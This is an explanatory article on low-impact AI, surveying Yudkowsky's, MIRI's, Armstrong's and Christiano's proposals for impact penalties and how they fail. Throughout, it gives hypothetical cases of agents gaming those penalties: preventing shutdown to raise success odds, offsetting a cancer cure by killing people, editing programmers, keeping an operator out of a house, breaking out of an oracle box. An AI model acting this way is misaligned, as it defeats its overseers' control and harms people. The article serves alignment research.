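# Low impact as an AI alignment problem: Yudkowsky's and MIRI's statement of it and its difficulties

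## The problem: doing a task without changing much else

Low impact is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. The problem is how to get a powerful AI to finish a limited job while leaving the rest of the world much as it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wrote about it on the wiki Arbital in 2015 and 2016. He and three MIRI colleagues also included it in a research agenda. In his Arbital article *Low impact*, he defined a low-impact agent as a hypothetical AI that avoids disastrous side effects by keeping its side effects small in general. He hoped that a machine could recognise a big change far more easily than a bad one.

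### Utility functions and the cauldron

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. An agent with such a function picks the action with the highest expected number, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky explained why alignment researchers think in these terms in a May 2016 talk at Stanford, available in abridged form as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. A traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for one car ride after another and go in circles. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that avoids this sort of waste behaves as if it had a consistent utility function, even if nobody wrote one into it.

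His main example was the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the part of Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fetch water. Suppose the broomstick has this utility function:

- U = 1 if the cauldron is full
- U = 0 if the cauldron is empty

This function concerns a single cauldron, whereas an order never to let a human come to harm would oblige a robot to watch over all of space and time. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought a real agent with this seemingly harmless function might well flood the workshop, as the broomstick does in the film, for two reasons.

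One problem is that the broomstick's utility function leaves out much of what its owner cares about. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the owner gives a full cauldron one point, but subtracts ten if the workshop floods and a thousand or more if somebody dies, and the list has no obvious end. These omissions would do little harm if the only possible outcomes were a full cauldron and an empty one, because the broomstick and its owner would rank those two the same way. They start to matter when the agent is capable enough to have other options, such as pouring in bucket after bucket.

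The other reason is that an agent can always make success a little more certain. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* considers a stricter version of the order, in which a single cauldron need only be 90 percent full by one o'clock. A few buckets should earn the top score. But the broomstick maximizes expected utility, and its confidence that the cauldron is full never reaches 1, since its cameras may be faulty or its memory corrupt. Each extra bucket makes success very slightly more probable, so some more laborious plan always scores higher. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, gave a less fanciful example in a 2016 talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A robot that walks over and makes a sandwich might succeed 99.9 percent of the time. If it also prevents people from switching it off, the figure might rise to 99.9999 percent.

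A cutoff solves part of this problem. If the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, it can find one, carry it out and stop. But limiting effort doesn't restrict the plan's effects. The broomstick could still pick a plan that floods the workshop, and as Arbital points out, it could fill the cauldron on time and destroy the world after one o'clock.

### Just painting the cars pink

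Yudkowsky framed the problem around a task AGI, an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities across many domains) that carries out a series of limited orders from its users. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a "Sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. A task AGI might be easier to make safe because it can check with its users as it works and needs no more power than its tasks require. Its makers would also have less to explain to it. How to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard to specify, but presumably easier than everything that humans value. Yudkowsky thought that building a task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One disadvantage is that its users would face an ongoing temptation to misuse it.

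Arbital's standard example is the task of painting all the cars on Earth pink. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, emphasized the word "just" in "just paint all cars pink". An AI that didn't understand this restriction might paint everything in the world pink to make sure it covered anything that might count as a car, or use nanotechnology that kept replicating after the last car was painted. The cars end up pink in each case, so a utility function that depends only on their colour would not rank an ordinary paint job above these outcomes.

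Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give a more serious example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the MIRI agenda, in which researchers ask an AI for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but not of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that would run experiments very fast but badly damage the biosphere.

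The low-impact approach adds a term to the utility function. In the Stanford talk, the broomstick's new function was:

- U = 1 − Impact(outcome) if the cauldron is full
- U = 0 − Impact(outcome) if the cauldron is empty

If Impact assigns a high number to a flood, the penalty outweighs the slight gain in certainty that the cauldron is full, and the agent prefers the plan that fills the cauldron while changing as little else as possible. Arbital's *Limited AGI* classes this approach as a hybrid of aligning an AI and limiting it, since an agent with a working penalty would not want to carry out large-scale plans. However, the formula doesn't specify how to calculate Impact.

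### Why a list of bad effects is not enough

Telling the agent which changes are bad might seem more direct. Yudkowsky described that option with a schema. People divide the world into variables Vᵢ, such as the water level in the workshop or the number of people alive, and each variable has a present value vᵢ. An agent does harm when it changes a variable from vᵢ to a new value and human utility falls as a result. Programmers could try to list the variables that matter and teach the agent not to change them.

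The list is value-laden, meaning that nobody can write it without information about what humans care about. Yudkowsky spoke of "Humean degrees of freedom" in it, after the philosopher David Hume, who argued that facts alone do not settle what ought to be. An AI could know all of physics and still not know which variables belong on the list, or what counts as, say, an "injury". The list would also be long, and one missing entry could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

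The list would also be a blacklist, which forbids what it names and permits everything else. A blacklist covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Suppose that, years after training, an AI learns to alter the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, which no one had imagined it could do. The list has no entry for ozone, so it permits the AI to alter the ozone layer. Yudkowsky used the term "context change" for such a shift, in which a safety measure that works while the AI is weak stops working when its abilities grow. An agent that tried to disturb fewer variables of any kind would leave the ozone alone even if no one had foreseen the danger.

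### The argument for a simple core

Yudkowsky never set out the case for low impact in numbered steps, but it comes to four premises:

1. Disastrous effects are all big effects, so an agent that avoids big effects avoids disasters.
2. The notion of a big effect has a simple core, and the notion of a bad effect does not.
3. Programmers can define a notion with a simple core, or an AI can learn it from a manageable amount of training.
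4. An AI can do enough useful work while keeping its impact small.

If all four hold, people could use a powerful AI somewhat safely before anyone knows how to teach a machine all of human values.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, gave the clearest reason to believe the first premise. The things a person cares about are part of the world, so the total change to them cannot exceed the total change to everything. The total change to everything may also be much simpler to specify. An agent that limits it therefore protects what people care about without knowing what that is.

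This argument works only if the measure counts everything and gives each thing enough weight. Killing one person, for example, rearranges very little matter, so a measure based on that alone would barely register it. Yudkowsky required that a safe measure have no edge cases in which an action rated low-impact destroys a lot of value, and that it not raise so many false alarms that every plan looks dangerous. The first requirement is hard to meet because a capable agent optimizing for a low score will search for those edge cases. The argument fails if the penalty has such loopholes, for example if it gives a low score to a plan that freezes everything within reach so that nothing changes.

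For the second premise, Yudkowsky offered a thought experiment about aliens whose way of making decisions is unlike ours. If they listed which effects are bad, we would have no reason to trust the list. But he wrote that it seems easy to imagine them devising a measure of big effects that we too would regard as safe, which would mean the measure did not depend on human values. He called this an intuition pump, and being able to picture the aliens succeeding is only weak evidence that they would. Wanted consequences also pose a problem for the premise. If an agent paints cars pink, people should notice the color, but the paint should not replicate. It is hard to explain the difference to the agent without saying which of these effects people would like.

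The third premise has two parts: a written definition has to give sensible answers even though, through the butterfly effect, every small act eventually disturbs the weather, and a learned notion has to keep working when the context changes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favoured learning, debated the second part with Yudkowsky in the comments on *Low impact*. Christiano proposed an agent that avoids altering a variable if it predicts that a human would call the alteration problematic. If the agent can grasp "big change" but not "important change", and 1 percent of big changes are important, a reasonable learner will predict at least as well as a rule that gives every big change a 1 percent chance of being important. The agent would then get the benefit of an impact measure without anybody designing one. Christiano also doubted that low impact has a clean theoretical definition.

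Yudkowsky replied that a network trained blindly to flag dangerous changes might learn some peculiar version of the concept and then fail when its options next expanded, much as an image classifier can mistake the right pattern of static for an object. If programmers understood the core of the concept, they could judge in advance how it would extend to new cases. He also worried about false alarms. Ten human checkers, each making four detailed and forty quick checks a day, can check 440 items daily. If the AI ranks the catastrophic item thousandth on its list of possible dangers, the checkers never reach it.

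Christiano's 1 percent argument is sound for cases like those in training. It applies less well to unfamiliar plans from a smarter agent, which is the situation Yudkowsky feared and which Christiano himself named as the main change of context to think about. Neither had experimental evidence. In a parallel exchange under Arbital's article on task AGI, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than an AI that avoids needless effects and reports the large ones it expects. Christiano doubted that low impact was the easier problem. He argued that an AI that can carry out instructions at all must already predict its users well, and that most errors in those predictions would be harmless.

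As for the fourth premise, much useful work is meant to have large effects. A cure for cancer changes death rates across the planet. A penalty on all change also penalizes that result, which gives the agent a reason for offsetting, or cancelling the wanted consequences of its task to reduce the penalty. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a related danger in *Low impact versus low side effects*. When the AI cannot bring the world close to the baseline, it has to choose between different ways of being far from it, and people may not like its choice. For instance, taking control of every human brain might be the easiest way to keep everything else close to the baseline.

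Yudkowsky said at Stanford, according to MIRI's transcript, "We can't figure out how to say 'low impact.'" He was less blunt on Arbital, where he wrote that low impact seems intuitively simpler than avoiding bad impacts, but "we don't know yet how to compactly state this core principle". Even after listing the ways the obvious definitions fail, he thought a much simpler core might still exist. One sign would be a formal definition that stood up to a few years of sceptical attack. Another, which he found "much more nerve-racking", would be an AI that learned to make low-impact plans although no one could define them.

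### Where the idea came from, and what became of the agenda

Armstrong had been posting about "reduced impact" AI since early 2012. He developed the idea with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper dated 2015 that appeared online in 2017. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wrote that most work on controlling AI tried to construct goals that would be safe even for a very powerful system. They wanted instead a general concept of low impact that would restrain such a system even if its goal was dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote that critics had mostly shot down Armstrong's early suggestions, and that this was "still progress compared to staring blankly at the problem".

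The Arbital articles date from the same period. *Safe impact measure* was last edited on 16 December 2015. The list of open subproblems followed on 15 March 2016 and was revised until mid-April. It announced that MIRI and related organizations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task AGI. The Stanford talk was in May.

Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote the MIRI agenda, also from 2016. Impact measures are one of its eight topics, alongside such problems as imitating humans reliably and getting a system to flag ambiguous cases. The agenda distinguishes two broad approaches. Value specification means writing down intended goals more accurately, while error tolerance means designing systems that avoid large side effects even when the goal is slightly wrong. The agenda does not sort the eight topics between the two, but impact measures closely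 fit its description of error tolerance. It also calls any solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on the AI never discovering some fact or never thinking of some strategy. Taylor acknowledged that the project assumed that future AI would resemble current machine learning, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that building a task-directed system was a good idea. She thought these assumptions plausible but was not confident that all three were true.

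Work on the agenda slowed within about a year. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported a shift in research priorities and the departure of Taylor and LaVictoire. In that year's fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) placed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", the problem of delegating work to an agent one can trust to do it. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI said it had reduced its focus on the agenda because the work had proved "less obviously tractable than our other research agendas thus far". The researchers working on it had moved to other projects. MIRI still called the problems highly important. Its judgement about tractability covered the agenda as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about impact measures.

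Others continued to work on low impact, often under the name *Impact Regularization*, which an online alignment forum uses for attempts to penalize an AI for affecting people too much. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals made up to then in *Low-impact agency* and still described the central idea as a hope.

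## Measuring impact against doing nothing, and the butterfly effect

The simplest candidate for the missing formula counts the things an action affects. In the Stanford talk, which MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky imagined a broomstick that models the world as a network of nodes, with arrows running from causes to effects. Its impact is the number of nodes it disturbs. The model is crude, but the count gives sensible answers. A careful pour disturbs the bucket, the cauldron and perhaps a patch of floor, while a flood disturbs the whole workshop.

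Then the broomstick learns Newton's law of gravitation. Every particle pulls on every other, so moving one disturbs everything in its future light cone, the region a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach. Yudkowsky estimated that his own hand was accelerating the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. The penalty counts effects regardless of their size, so every action now gets the maximum penalty. Even deciding to do nothing gets it because, as Arbital notes, transistors move electrons when they switch. Subtracting the same number from every option leaves their ranking unchanged, so the broomstick goes back to flooding the workshop.

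This is a context change that requires no new powers, only a better model of the world. During training, the agent would choose plans with few side effects, so its programmers would have good reason to think the penalty worked. The penalty would fail when the agent's understanding of physics improved, possibly after the agent had become too intelligent to shut down.

### Distance from the null action

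A better measure would take account of how much each thing changes. The talk's version compares the world after an action a with the world after the null action Ø, the option of doing nothing:

- Impact(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(Ø)‖

Here xᵢ is the value of the i-th variable, such as the position of a particle, and the formula adds up the distances for all the variables. Arbital gives a more general form, which compares whole policies, or rules for choosing actions:

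- Impact(πₖ) is proportional to E[‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖]

Here π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, πₖ is the policy under consideration, o is the outcome, and E is the average over everything the agent thinks might happen. The moon's tiny acceleration now adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The formula needs a measure of distance that still works when the agent's model of physics changes. If programmers define impact as the movement of atoms, measured impact drops to zero when the agent concludes that only quarks exist. Arbital supposes, for the sake of argument, a language for describing universes in which the distance between two outcomes is always obvious, whether the model describes atoms, quantum fields or chess moves, but concedes that this already sounds far from trivial.

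Doing nothing is also harder to define than it looks. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a robot carrying a heavy box can still cause harm by suddenly stopping. They suggested comparing the agent with a policy already known to be safe, even if that policy does the job poorly. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observed that a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash, and designing a safe default for such tasks remains an open problem.

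Programmers must also decide when the imagined inaction begins. Naiff and Goel note that comparing the present with the world as it was when the agent started gives the agent a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but encourages offsetting. A third baseline, in which the agent stops only now, ignores what it did earlier but can miss delayed effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact one step later and breaks only when it reaches the end of the belt. The paper proposes simulating both futures forward, with the agent idle in each. Lindner and colleagues objected that an agent that must be idle after its next move cannot plan a jump, because it cannot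 plan the landing.

### Chaotic permissiveness

Even if programmers settle all this, the weather still causes trouble because it is chaotic. A tiny disturbance today may produce completely different weather in a year, so almost any action will eventually move every air molecule far from where it would have been under the null action. Yudkowsky concluded that the agent might as well put the molecules where it wants them. It could build structures out of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, or steer a hurricane, and receive no larger an impact penalty than it would for a twitch. Arbital's name for this is chaotic permissiveness.

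Suppose that a hurricane depends on many independent random bits and occurs if an odd number of them are 1. Flipping any single bit then turns a hurricane into calm weather, or the reverse. Let the distance between two outcomes be 1 if a hurricane occurs in only one of them, and 0 otherwise. If the agent twitches and flips one bit while the others stay fixed, the outcome is certain to change, so the expected distance from the null outcome is 1. If the agent instead causes a hurricane on purpose, the outcome differs from the null outcome only when there would otherwise have been no hurricane, which is about half the time. The expected distance is then 0.5, so the twitch gets twice the penalty of the deliberate hurricane.

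An ordinary task would disturb many bits. If an odd and an even number of flips are equally likely, the task scores 0.5, the same as the deliberate hurricane. Changing the size of the penalty does not help. As Lindner and colleagues describe, an agent under a heavy penalty does nothing, while an agent under a penalty light enough to let it act can cause real damage, because the measure does not distinguish damage from chaos.

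### Comparing probabilities

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way around this in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), four years before the Stanford talk. In his setup, one AI writes the code for a second AI and sends it down a wire, and a random event has a small chance of erasing the code on the way. The first AI estimates how probable various futures are if the code arrives and if it does not, and the penalty depends on the difference.

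Comparing the two cases world by world fails because every exact world either contains the second AI or doesn't, so its probability is near zero in one of the cases. Armstrong therefore grouped similar worlds by asking a huge number of questions about each, under the heading "Twenty (million) questions". His examples included every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and ticket prices for travelling circuses.

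In their later paper, Armstrong and Levinstein raised the number to twenty billion. They write X for the event that the AI is turned on, ¬X for the event that it is not, and V_w for the list of answers that describes a world w. The agent maximizes U = u − μR, where u is a bounded score for the task, μ sets the weight of the penalty, and

- R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The agent only estimates how its existence would change the probabilities of the billions of variables, so nobody has to measure them. To count as low impact, an AI that seized control of the world would have to leave the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures on the Shanghai stock exchange looking undisturbed.

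Taken literally, this formula can miss a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the possible lists of answers outnumber the particles in the reachable universe, so any single list is extremely improbable with or without the AI. An AI could therefore shift the world into a completely different range of lists without much changing the probability of any one of them. They say softer versions of the maximum might work. The MIRI agenda by Taylor and colleagues restates the proposal in a form that does not have this flaw. It uses a null policy, a variable V that sums up the world in a few key features, and the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far.

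In the hurricane illustration, comparing probabilities reverses the ranking. Suppose there are 50 other bits, and the agent knows only that each has a 0.1 chance of being 1. Flipping the agent's own bit changes the probability of a hurricane by (1 − 2 × 0.1)⁵⁰, or 0.8⁵⁰.

| Action | Expected distance from the null outcome | Change in the probability of a hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| A twitch that flips one bit | 1 | about 0.000014 |
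| A deliberate hurricane | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The two columns differ in when the agent takes the average. An expected distance compares the outcomes case by case and then averages the differences. Armstrong's method calculates the probabilities first and then compares them, so changes in unpredictable directions cancel. In his 2012 post, Armstrong warns against reversing this order, because someone who suspects that the AI will move a hurricane from one unknown place to another would then record a large impact without knowing where it will strike. Naiff and Goel argue that only predictable impact should count, yet one of their sample formulas takes the average last and so penalizes chaotic differences too.

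### The 2012 debate

Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He predicted that an AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought a huge penalty defined over the whole world was "an obvious recipe" for something that would exert a great deal of power.

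Paul Christiano shared his pessimism about the proposal but thought this criticism failed. If the task is worth at most 1 and the AI can always do nothing, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for nanotechnology and less than the value of the task for some useful plan.

Yudkowsky answered that physics is not stable enough for this. Even the firing of transistors in a sealed box has effects that grow without limit, so the AI would always choose an output that counted as the null action. It would then pursue its goals through whatever the definition of "null" did not specify, such as the timing of its display.

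Christiano responded that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Shuffling electrons may decide whether a hurricane strikes, but it hardly changes the probability the AI assigns to a hurricane. A chaotic system with many random inputs has much the same distribution of outcomes whatever happens to any single input.

Yudkowsky countered with the example of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its "yes" makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realizes this and breaks out of its box to destroy Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano replied that a sneeze can help cause or prevent a hurricane without changing the probability of one, and he offered the XOR of a million events as a model. A commenter called Wedrifid objected that even slight information about every other input makes the last one informative.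 Christiano pointed out that the effect shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs the AI does not know almost perfectly.

Wedrifid then offered a more plausible chain of events. Researchers ask an oracle whether a certain program ever halts, and the answer amounts to the proof of a theorem, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new source of energy. An oracle that understood people and economics could foresee this. Refusing to answer might have an even larger effect, since it would show that the answer mattered. Yudkowsky said he would have made the same point with an answer that predictably led a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the oracle would go to extreme lengths to reunite them.

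Christiano returned to a narrower design from his first reply. The AI sits in a well-insulated box, and the penalty covers only the world outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes the operators destroy everything in the box except a register that holds the answer, which they read once the hour is over. The breakup and the new physics come too late to count toward the penalty, so the AI has no reason to prevent them. Yudkowsky asked whether this was just an AI that cares only about the next hour, has a short output and gets blown up afterwards. As far as he could tell, none of its safety came from an impact measure. Christiano said that the penalty gave the AI a reason not to break out during the hour, which amounted to a formal version of "stay in the box". He had pursued the argument only to show that butterfly effects were no obstacle, and he doubted that Armstrong's more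 general aim was achievable.

Christiano was right that chaotic, unpredictable disturbances do not increase a penalty that compares the AI's own probabilities, and later researchers mostly agreed with him. Armstrong and Levinstein gave the example of an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, after which the voter tips a close election. They did not count this as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it.

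Yudkowsky and Wedrifid showed that this leaves predictable consequences untouched, and a more capable AI predicts more of them. If the agent in the illustration learned 48 of the 50 bits, its twitch would change the probability of a hurricane by 0.8², or 0.64. If the known bits already put that probability at 0.82, deliberately causing a hurricane would add only 0.18, so the twitch would be penalized more than the deliberate hurricane. That would be another context change. The sealed box avoids this problem by ignoring everything that happens later, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that most of its safety came from elsewhere.

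His prediction about nanotechnology holds only under certain conditions. Christiano's limit protects against it when the AI foresees the side effects before acting and the measure registers the nanotechnology. An AI that notices a side effect only after acting can no longer avoid it by doing nothing, and reversing it may then be the option with the lowest penalty. Armstrong tried to fix this by penalizing the largest deviation in any variable at any moment, so that a takeover would count even if the AI reversed the effects afterwards. He accepted that an AI able to trace its effect on even one variable, such as the Dow Jones average, would do nothing.

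### Counting only what the agent can foresee

Arbital raises a moral objection to measuring only foreseeable effects: would it be acceptable to release a poison into the environment as long as nobody knew who would be hurt? Whether the measure counts this harm depends on which variables it includes. Suppose a poison kills one in 10,000 people in a city of ten million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.0001, so a measure based on the largest change to any individual would show almost no impact. A measure that includes the city's total number of deaths would show about a thousand more. Comparing probabilities can therefore detect the harm, but only if the designers include the right totals.

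The objection is stronger when the agent doesn't know whether a substance is poisonous, because the penalty then rewards ignorance. Armstrong and Levinstein had a related worry, that the agent might modify the prediction system it uses to calculate the penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that deliberately building an agent that predicts badly wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

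Foreseeable effects are also not always the important ones. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

The statistical part of the idea works on a small scale. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a test world on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple patterns of live and dead cells can grow chaotically. To score an agent's side effects, they sample 1,000 later states of the world with the agent's actions and 1,000 without, and compare the average densities of each type of cell using earth mover's distance. Two random patterns of similar density therefore count as close even if no individual cell matches. Two runs without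 any agent still differ by about 10 percent of the average number of randomly changing cells, but the gap shrinks as the samples grow. Wainwright and Eckersley used the measure only to grade agents, not to train them. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned the comparison of probabilities into a working penalty.

### Reasons to hold the world still

A penalty for deviating from the null course also gives the agent a reason to control anything that might deviate from it. Arbital calls this a stasis incentive. If an AI expects to receive many tasks that will each disturb the weather, it could avoid repeated penalties by building a weather-control system during the first one. In Arbital's version, it paints the cars with nanomachines that quietly assemble the system. The weather has already changed once, but later tasks will no longer disturb it.

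People react to what an AI does, so the AI might edit its programmers to make them behave as they would have if it had done nothing. In the most extreme case, it spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the null course. These plans are enormous interventions, but they can still count as low impact because the formula measures how closely the world follows a predicted path, and a powerful agent can often keep the world closer to that path than the world would stay on its own. Whether they do depends on how heavily the measure penalizes the machinery of control. Armstrong's maximum over time was meant to make that penalty heavy enough.

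### Penalties that outgrow their probabilities

An agent can also become preoccupied with the penalty itself. Arbital describes a penalty proposed on a whiteboard that had the form X/Y, where Y could be very close to zero in some imaginable universes. Yudkowsky objected to the denominator. A near-zero Y could make the penalty vast, so the agent would have spent all its effort on making the tiny probabilities of such penalties even smaller.

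The general rule is that a penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it shrinks. Suppose a series of increasingly strange scenarios has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and penalties of 3, 9, 27 and so on. Their contributions to the expected penalty are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and rising, so the strangest scenarios contribute most and the total is infinite. An agent might think of such scenarios only after becoming superhuman, in which case the fault would not appear in training.

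Armstrong and Levinstein noted that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives an infinite penalty here because the AI is certainly on in one case and certainly off in the other. They suggested bounded alternatives. Even with a finite penalty, somebody has to choose its weight, μ. The obvious method is to start with μ high enough that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might skip past the safe range, if there is one.

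### The backup AGI

Armstrong also noticed a problem with using the null action as a baseline when there are two AGIs. Suppose two AGIs share a task and either would finish it alone if the other failed. Each reasons that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same work, so its own impact is close to zero. Together they can have a very large impact that neither is penalized for.

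An agent might create this situation by building its own backup. During the first task, the backup changes little because the pair takes the same steps the agent would have taken alone. By the second task, each can treat its own contribution as negligible. Programmers could make the agent count the backup's effects on later tasks, but an agent that minimizes its impact across tasks again has a reason to control the weather, or to persuade its programmers to give it less disruptive work.

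Armstrong and Levinstein found a use for the same loophole. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving a correct coordinate has little impact. Both are in fact switched on, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each must then act as though the other were off while watching it work.

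They also recognized that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. Making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others would deal with that case. But they called this a patch, and cautioned that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

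## Separating wanted consequences from side effects without human values

Suppose someone finds a good measure of distance from the null action, one that ignores the weather, and asks an agent to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. If the agent succeeds, fewer people die each year than if it had done nothing, and the measure counts that as a change. On Arbital, Yudkowsky described the worst form of offsetting, in which an agent tracks the global death rate and, after curing cancer, kills enough people to keep the yearly figure where it was. In a milder case, the agent paints the cars pink and then interferes with people's eyesight so that nobody notices.

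The problem grows with the importance of the task. People might use a task AGI to make it less likely that some other AI turns the Earth into paperclips. Success would affect every galaxy the other AI would have consumed, and the penalty for that might be so large that the agent's other effects would make no difference to it. To reduce the penalty, the agent might pick the version of the plan least likely to work. It might also restore the danger to its old level afterwards, which Yudkowsky imagined it doing by building devices that randomly generate hostile AIs.

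### Which consequences to exempt

Exempting everything that follows from the finished task would let people notice their pink cars and death rates fall, but it would also allow harmful consequences. If the agent used paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, the exemption would cover their replication. It would also cover a cancer cure that went on multiplying until it consumed the biosphere. Exempting only the acceptable consequences would rule this out, but somebody would have to tell the agent what people find acceptable. That is a question about values, and Yudkowsky had turned to low impact because it seemed simpler than "low badness".

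Yudkowsky looked for a distinction that didn't depend on human values and tentatively suggested typicality. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to see that it is pink, and only a few destroy the world. Perhaps the agent could allow whatever follows from most ways of doing the task and treat any unusually large consequence as a side effect.

He immediately doubted this, because "most" requires a way of counting and he didn't know which one would give the right answer. If someone counted each possible nanomachine design as a separate way of painting a car, ordinary paint might be the exception. He also considered an AGI that shuts down a nuclear power plant. People would want it to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, not to aim for the amount a typical shutdown releases. A cap at the typical level would permit a cleaner shutdown but give the agent no reason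 to choose one.

Yudkowsky listed some cases that a value-free measure would have to sort correctly. "Disallowed impact" here means impact beyond what the task permits.

| Consequence | Disallowed impact |
|---|---|
| After a cancer cure, people notice they are well, hospitals earn less and the world's population rises | Low |
| Ordinary pink paint changes the light coming off the cars, and their owners gasp | Low |
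| A task AGI does something clever that makes a hostile AI less likely to consume the galaxies | Low |
| The shutdown of a nuclear plant releases radioactivity | High |
| Pink nanomachines go on replicating and eat some bystanders | High |

Sorting the effects by size alone doesn't produce these groups. The fate of the galaxies and a rise in the world's population both belong in the low group, even though the first is the largest effect in the table and the second is a bigger change than a leak from one power plant. Yudkowsky thought a generic measure might still sort the effects correctly, though he found it hard to see how.

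### A house nobody may enter

Taylor and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the MIRI agenda with the example of an AI asked to build a house for a homeless family. The AI should not tear down nearby houses for materials. But improving the family's circumstances is also a large effect, and it is the reason for building the house. Designers could add a penalty for demolishing houses, but they couldn't foresee every such penalty the AI would need.

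In a second version, the house is for the AI's operator. Living there for years would affect the operator's career and the local economy, and a penalty like Armstrong's would count all these effects. The AI might therefore get a better score by building the house and then keeping the operator out.

The agenda suggests using causal counterfactuals, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized. They make precise what would have happened if one variable had been different. An effect would count as a "follow-on effect", and escape the penalty, if it was causally downstream of achieving the goal. The operator's moving in would be exempt because it happens as a result of the house existing, while the neighbours' loss of their homes would be penalized because it results from how the AI got its materials.

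This resembles the exemption that Yudkowsky rejected, but it might handle the nanomachines better. If the goal is only that the cars be pink, the replication comes from the paint rather than the colour, since turning the cars pink in some other way would not cause it. The result depends on how narrowly the designers describe the goal. Even a narrow description would exempt nanomachines that start to replicate when they detect that their car is pink.

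Taylor and colleagues pointed out exceptions of their own. A badly designed house may eventually collapse, a follow-on effect nobody intended. Spending money on materials is not a follow-on effect, but people will tolerate it. They suggested that the AI ask its operator about such cases.

Yudkowsky had a similar fallback in case the distinction turned out to depend on values. For each task, operators could list the few further effects they wanted, and the agent would minimize all others. For a cancer cure, they might allow people to feel healthier and more people to be alive and using resources. Alternatively, the agent could report all the large effects of a plan in order of size, and the operators would decide which to accept, so the measure would not have to identify which effects were bad. A list of exemptions creates a new danger, because an agent whose penalty shrinks when its programmers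 exempt more effects has a reason to influence them, perhaps into exempting something by mistake.

### Learning what people mind

Christiano thought an AI could learn to make most of these judgements itself, using its grasp of "big change" to predict "important change". In the comments on Arbital, he also gave practical reasons for preferring this to a separate definition of impact. Learning had a better track record than working things out by hand, and it would fit into existing systems, whereas a hand-written measure seemed to require big changes to how people build AI. An AI that predicted badly would just identify many variables that a human might not want changed, and could be careful with all of them.

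He guessed at two reasons why Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky may have believed that people could specify a measure that would generalize better than a learned one. Or he may have feared that an AI capable of learning the cautious strategy would instead adopt one that did better in simple environments but generalized worse.

Yudkowsky replied that he feared an AI might learn a peculiar concept. He wrote that safety systems that had generalized from labelled data in ways their makers did not fully understand were "nigh-inevitable recipes for disaster". He also expected that people would not want to make a limited AGI so intelligent that they could take all its learning for granted. He thought they would use known algorithms, and that an explicit idea of low impact might help with the training. He said he would worry much less if there were a simple, trainable concept that covered everything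 an AGI shouldn't do, left room for important work and survived strong optimization.

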